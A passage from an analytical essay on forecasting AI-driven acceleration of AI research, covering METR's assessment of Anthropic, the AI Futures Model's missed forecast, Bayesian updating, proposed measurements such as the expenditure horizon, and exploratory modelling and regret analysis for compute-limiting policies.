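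METR's assessment of Anthropic soon provided a case in which the two diverged. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If compute supplies half of normal progress and its contribution stays the same, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as normal. *AI 2027* had a software speed-up of 1.9 at the end of 2026. In August, the research speed-up had seemed to be among the quantities furthest behind the scenario.

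This was the most severe test of the AI Futures Model so far. The group had recorded its distributions less than three months earlier, and the evidence came from outside the group. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026. Its forecast was too slow, as were those of most human forecasters over the same period, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

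How badly the model failed depends on METR's rough estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. If AI accounts for 80% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale, its part is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR's plausible range for the total, 1.3 to 3, gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's part. A model that assigns a 4% probability to a true value of 1.7 should assign a higher probability to METR reporting 1.7, because some of the reports would be overestimates.

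Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In these runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The median date was later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

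Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from data, but it relies on the few runs that had looked extreme, which use the least supported parts of the parameter ranges. The 1.7 also can no longer test the model, since the remaining runs were chosen to match it. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. This new prediction is a severe test because the group's August forecasts put the date considerably later.

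### How much a confirmed trend proves

Suppose two models project the same growth in compute, revenue and capabilities until AI takes over research at the end of 2027. They differ only in r, which is 1.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months, as in the earlier example, ten doublings then take 35 months in the first model and 121 months in the second.

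Before the takeover, r has only a small effect on what anyone can observe. Say that the observed trend had a probability of 0.5 under the first model and 0.4 under the second. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each model after seeing the evidence. For somebody who began at even odds:

P(r = 1.2 | trend) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.56

Years of accurate predictions have raised this person's confidence from 50% to 56%. Reaching 95% would take 14 independent results of the same strength. *AI 2027* had 15 graded predictions, but they are far from independent, since a good year for chip supply raises compute, benchmark scores and revenue together.

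An observation made while the feedback loop is running distinguishes the two models much better. With compute held fixed, the second doubling should take 5.2 months in the first model and 6.9 months in the second. Suppose that, given measurement error, the chance of observing a second doubling faster than the first is 0.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second.

| Evidence | Probability if r = 1.2 | Probability if r = 0.8 | Belief in r = 1.2 afterwards |
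|---|---|---|---|
| Trend to 2027 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% |
| Faster second doubling | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.08 | 83% |

Adding years of confirmed trend to the one good observation raises the result by only three points.

The same rule shows how much the November failure should lower confidence in the August distribution. Someone who was 80% confident in that distribution, and gave the other 20% to a rival model with a 30% chance of a speed-up that large, should have ended up only 35% confident in the August distribution. The rival is invented, and the calculation takes METR's figure at face value, but even a modest alternative gains a lot of credibility when the favoured model gave the outcome a 4% chance.

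### What would tell the models apart

Three measurements depend directly on the strength of the loop, and companies could start on all of them before AI takes over research.

**Research productivity per unit of capability.** Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at 15% more research effort per ECI point, compared with a recent 9%. Over five points, about four months of progress, research effort would rise 2-fold at the threshold rate and 1.5-fold at the recent rate. METR's pilot, which randomly assigned people an older or a newer model, has the right design for measuring this rate. It would have to cover many kinds of research, and companies would have to repeat it with each model.

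Changes in companies' cost shares could help estimate how easily AI labour substitutes for compute. Suppose a company spends equal amounts on AI researchers and on compute for experiments, and then the price of AI labour halves. AI labour's share of this spending rises to 67% if the elasticity of substitution is 2, but falls to 41% if it is 0.5. This change would be much easier to see in a company's accounts than the effect of extra labour on output. The main complication is that the share also rises when AI becomes able to do new tasks, which may be why the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference grew 100-fold.

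**Progress when compute is fixed.** Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, but one could freeze the compute budgets of a few teams. Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and counting the resulting innovations. They also proposed training the same methods at increasing sizes to see whether findings from small runs hold up in large ones. A third experiment would separate the gains from better training data and better algorithms, because a software intelligence explosion is less likely if most past progress came from data. They noted that only a few organisations have enough compute to test methods at the largest scale, and doubted that experiments alone would settle the question.

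### What the companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues paired each term in their condition with the data that would pin it down. Their main requests were:

| Data | What it would help estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | How fast algorithms improve |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | Growth in human research effort |
| Compute for experiments and for AI researchers, by field and over time | Cost shares, and whether experiments hold back AI labour |
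| Total research spending, with a price index for its inputs | Growth in research effort, without needing the shares |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to research |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They think companies could fairly easily track researcher headcount, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Because these figures are commercially sensitive, they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Those totals would hide how strong the loop is at the leading company, but they would be much better than having no figures for inference spending.

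Their list also includes the time researchers spend on each activity and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Both affect whether people can still oversee the research. A modeller could also use the time data to check which tasks AI has taken over.

### The expenditure horizon

Outsiders can make some measurements without a company's help. METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher make the same improvement on a problem. The agent is better value below that budget and the human above it.

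The data came from METR's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Each of six models started from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. METR estimated that human effort on the contest since 2024 was worth about $250,000, so it concluded that agents working alone had barely affected progress there.

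The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon is $3,300 if a 1% improvement costs $2,500 of human work, but $120 if it costs $1,000 and $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The ranking of the models barely changes, so the measure is better for tracking successive models than for comparing AI with people. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and half of the speed-up from GPT-5.5, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

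The contest also shows that parameter values estimated from a small problem can be misleading. The human effort behind each 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Taken literally, this means ideas were not getting harder to find, so β is about zero and r is infinite. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", which may be true of a model that trains in two minutes but not of one that takes months.

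METR expects the horizon to stop existing at some point, because the two curves never cross if agents outperform people at every budget. If that happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many companies' definitions of automated research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The study will get harder to repeat, because newer models may have seen the contest's later solutions in training, and a more recent starting point already contains the work of earlier agents.

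### Whether the signs would come in time

Companies have begun to disclose more. Besides OpenAI's figures on coding inference, Anthropic has reported on contributor productivity, AI's role in development, the resources it uses and its ability to intervene when agents do research, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave METR's staff access to internal data for eleven weeks. Anthropic made redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That reason is plausible, and it will apply even more strongly to the measurements modellers most need.

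People can also disagree about when to act on a published number. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read the same policy alongside METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most other proposed metrics have no threshold.

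Timing is the larger problem. METR calls acceleration in capabilities an intrinsically lagging measure, because it appears only once a new model has the capabilities. Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later, in November 2026. If r were 1.2 and the first doubling took two months instead of six, all ten doublings would take less than 12 months, and algorithms would be a thousand times as efficient before a report with the same delay came out. If the feedback were only just strong enough to sustain itself, a benchmark chart might not show that it had crossed that threshold.

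Cost shares and trials of new models would give earlier warning because a company could collect this data while a model is still in internal use. *Comprehension Audits* mentions a proposal by Lifland and others to require a delay before a company uses a new model for AI research. The delay would also give evaluators time to measure how much the model speeds up that research before its successors depend on it.

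## Using the models to explore scenarios

Governments and companies may have to act before the feedback loop has run long enough for anyone to measure it and tell which model is right. Strong and weak feedback call for different rules on how AI companies use their compute. The models can still help people choose those rules if users stop treating each run as a prediction.

In 1982, analysts at RAND, the American policy research organisation, argued about whether their combat simulations should be able to predict wars. Argentina had invaded the Falkland Islands, and a British task force needed about two months to get there. Sceptics challenged their modelling colleagues to use that time to predict the course of the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations existed to provide insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

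### Exploratory modelling

RAND published an answer ten years later. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) distinguishes two uses of models. Engineers can check a digital wind tunnel against experiments and then use it in place of the real thing. But nobody can repeat a world war to check a combat model, so running that model is only an experiment on the model itself. The result has the form "if we assume X, then Y follows computationally". The journal version, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), warns that people often confuse the two uses.

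An exploratory modeller runs many models and looks for conclusions that hold in all the plausible ones. A single run can also be a counterexample. If someone claims that AI progress can't accelerate while compute is fixed, one plausible model in which it does refutes the claim, though it doesn't show that acceleration is likely.

System dynamics modellers later adopted the method. *A Bright Future for System Dynamics* (Pruyt and Kwakkel, 2012) recommends it for deep uncertainty, where people can list the possibilities but can't rank them by likelihood. AI modelling partly fits this description. Forecasters do rank the possible values of r, but they disagree about the ranking, and the evidence can't yet settle the dispute.

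Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND turned these ideas into a procedure called robust decision making:

1. List the policies under consideration, the goals and the uncertain inputs.
2. Simulate every policy under a wide range of assumptions.
3. Find the combinations of assumptions that make each policy fail.
4. Look for a policy that does tolerably across the whole range, or revise one so that it responds to warning signs, and test again.

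In an early study, Lempert and David Robalino compared a carbon tax with a combination of the tax and subsidies for low-carbon technology. Their agent-based model had 30 uncertain inputs, and a search algorithm picked 1,611 very different settings for them. Every setting reproduced the economic growth and energy use of 1950 to 2000, yet projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The ranking of the policies was much more stable, with the combination doing better unless climate damage was small or new technology spread easily without help. They then searched the inputs they hadn't yet examined for settings that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

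### Three policies and four scenarios

In an invented example of the comparison, a government is choosing between three policies for AI companies: no limit, a permanent cap on compute for AI research, and a rule that companies must wait nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. It doesn't know whether the feedback from AI to AI research is weak or strong, or whether making advanced AI safe is easy or hard. These two uncertainties give four scenarios.

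Each cell below shows a score out of 100 that combines the benefits of AI with the harm from accidents. The number in brackets is the regret, the gap between that score and the best score any policy gets in the same scenario.

| Policy | Weak feedback, easy safety | Weak feedback, hard safety | Strong feedback, easy safety | Strong feedback, hard safety | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
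| No limit | 90 (0) | 70 (2) | 100 (0) | 0 (70) | 70 |
| Compute cap | 50 (40) | 60 (12) | 60 (40) | 70 (0) | 40 |
| Nine-month lag | 85 (5) | 72 (0) | 80 (20) | 45 (25) | 25 |

Having no limit is the best policy in two scenarios and fails badly in only one. The lag is best in only one, but its regret never exceeds 25, so a government that mainly wants to avoid large mistakes would choose it.

The government doesn't need an exact probability for the dangerous scenario in the last column. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, the lag has the highest average score whenever the chance of the dangerous one is between about 15% and 47%. Two advisers who put that chance at 20% and 45% would therefore support the same policy, but one who puts it at 5% would prefer no limit.

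The result also depends on how the government compares policies. A government that looks only at each policy's worst score would pick the cap, which never falls below 50, over the lag, which falls to 45. Adding a policy to the list can also change the regret of the others. Suppose the list also included a total pause that scores 95 in the dangerous scenario and 20 in the others. Its largest regret is 80, so a government trying to minimize its largest regret would not choose it. But the pause raises the lag's largest regret to 50, so that government would now choose the cap, whose largest regret is still 40.

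A feedback model could supply only part of each score, such as how many months a policy gains. The value of those months and the chance of an accident would have to come from somewhere else.

### Comparing policies with the AI models

Epoch AI runs a website where readers can change GATE's inputs and see how the results change. In the site's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as "conditional forecasts" and considers the numbers much less reliable than the broad dynamics.

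Exploration also makes numerical errors more likely, because people try unusual settings. GATE's program has to find the best path of investment for the whole economy, and for some inputs it may fail. Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly when a result looks strange. If the result then changes a lot, it is probably a numerical error.

The AI Futures Project forecasts only the case where AI goes as fast as is technically feasible, which also makes its model better for comparing policies. A forecast that included a 30% chance of regulation, for example, couldn't be used for the "no limit" row of a regret table.

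The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) uses the model to compare two policies that start when companies reach the Automated Coder. Under the first, companies must spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities, and the group assumed that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The second policy is a nine-month lag like the one in the example.

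With the median settings of two of the model's developers, the lag led to faster progress than the compute rule at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. The group values extra time most at high levels, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety work. The lag has a larger effect when feedback is strong, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the lag to change little. This is probably the exercise's most useful finding, because it doesn't depend on a date. The group would still prefer a limit on each company's assessed risk, but thinks that would take more preparation and be harder to run well.

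Some conclusions about compute limits also hold however easily AI researchers and experiments substitute for each other. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and a rule cuts the compute for both AI researchers and experiments to a tenth. In the standard formula, research effort then falls to a tenth at any elasticity of substitution, because both inputs shrink by the same proportion. If the rule covers only experiments and the two inputs have equal weights, effort falls to 18% of its former level at an elasticity of 0.5 and to 43% at an elasticity of 2. A regulator unsure about substitution could therefore predict the effect of a rule on all research compute more confidently than that of a rule on experiments alone.

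Compute growth could also slow without any new policy. Researchers have combined a model linking training compute to AI's time horizon with OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, to estimate how much delay a slowdown would cause. The delay depends on whether algorithmic progress would slow too. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, with compute and algorithms each supplying half of the growth, and then the growth rate of compute halves. Ten more doublings, which would have taken 40 months, would take about 53 if algorithms keep improving at the old pace, but 80 if algorithmic progress also slows by half because researchers lack compute for experiments.

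Scenarios can also be built without a simulation. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed 25 parameters that could shape advanced AI and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions. Two of these are whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with the help of 20 experts. They chose not to assign likelihoods because they wanted policymakers to consider each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

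### Readers who keep only the date

The main objection to using models this way is that readers remember the date and forget the conditions. The reception of *AI 2027* is some evidence for this. Its title names a single year, although its developers' median forecasts were later and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

When the December 2025 model gave later dates, the press treated the change as a postponement. The headline of the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026) suggests that an expert had set a schedule and missed it, but the article quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication. The group soon published a correction. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of it, *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed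 Since AI 2027*, the developers were never confident that AI with general human abilities would arrive in 2027.

Critics have also complained about a video that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made about the scenario. One wrote that it left out how much the conclusions depended on the developers' intuitions. Another suggested that a range in the title, such as "AI 2027–2047", would have made the uncertainty harder to ignore.

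The developers sometimes drop the condition too. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecast assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development much, but the title leaves this out, and "After All" encourages people to think that 2027 had been the prediction all along.

These examples show how headlines and a few commentators treated the work, not what most readers believed. A survey asking people what they thought *AI 2027* claimed would be much better evidence.

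Modellers reply that doing without a written model is worse, because people still act on assumptions about AI and nobody else can inspect them. Forrester made this argument for system dynamics in the early 1970s, and Lifland's reply to titotal was similar. The argument has some merit, since titotal could criticise the curve in the April 2025 model only because its developers had published the equations.

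This defence of models works well for people who will argue about the equations, but less well for people who see only a date. Someone with a vague feeling that powerful AI is close has probably not planned around a particular year, whereas a date from a simulation can look like a measurement. Bankes warned that models can provide an "illusion of analytic certainty", which a vague feeling does not provide.

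### How scenarios can mislead careful readers

Readers who remember every condition can still reach the wrong conclusion if all the scenarios share a structural assumption. If capability is A × T, a cap on training compute only slows progress, because algorithms keep improving. Under the min equation, the cap can stop progress. Thousands of runs of either equation alone would make the effect of the cap look certain. The AI Futures Project's comparison of policies has this weakness, because it ran both developers' settings through the same simulation.

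Visitors to a web tool can also take its default settings as a forecast, regardless of the documentation. Few have their own estimate of the elasticity of substitution, so many will probably look at the first chart and leave. The AI Futures Model's website opens with the version based on coding uplift and keeps the time-horizon and revenue versions in a menu. This default would matter if the three versions gave very different dates, but it matters little while the dates are similar. Developers could open the tool with several contrasting runs side by side, or ask visitors to choose the main inputs before showing a date.

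A range that looks wide may also leave out the case that matters. Lempert and Robalino capped the spread of new technologies at the fastest rate seen in the past. That was sensible for power stations, but a similar limit in an AI model would rule out a software intelligence explosion by assumption.

The Centre for Future Generations' set has two such gaps, which are easy to find because the researchers published their parameters and reasoning:

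- The largest training run starts out growing between 2.5- and 3.5-fold a year, depending on the scenario, and the growth then slows. Training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year, so even the fastest scenario starts below the trend.
- The researchers left out scenarios with powerful openly released models but no large-scale misuse. They explained that misuse was more relevant to policy, not that the missing case was unlikely. But a government that used the set to test a ban on releasing such models would find misuse to prevent in every scenario where the ban applied.

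### Reporting a result

Modellers could avoid many of these problems by following four rules when they publish a number:

1. Name the kind of claim: a consequence of assumptions, a conditional projection, a probability or a forecast. The developers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, introduced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction".
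2. Put the condition in the same sentence as the date, and in the headline if the date is there.
3. List the inputs that somebody guessed, and show how the result changes with another reasonable value for the most important ones.
4. Give the result under at least one rival equation that could also fit the past.

In the three-number model of coding uplift, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028 if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and uplift minus one keeps doubling every five months. Today's uplift, the doubling time and the target uplift are all judgments. With the slower doubling time that METR's survey implies for the past year, the date is early 2029. If uplift instead keeps rising by the same amount each month as it does now, the date is 2037.

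The straight line is a serious alternative to the exponential because the answers in METR's survey are closer to steady addition than to repeated doubling, though Anthropic's surveys of coding speed fit the exponential better. Readers who see the dates 2028 and 2037 together can tell that the shape of the curve matters more than any of the three inputs, and can ask for evidence about that shape.
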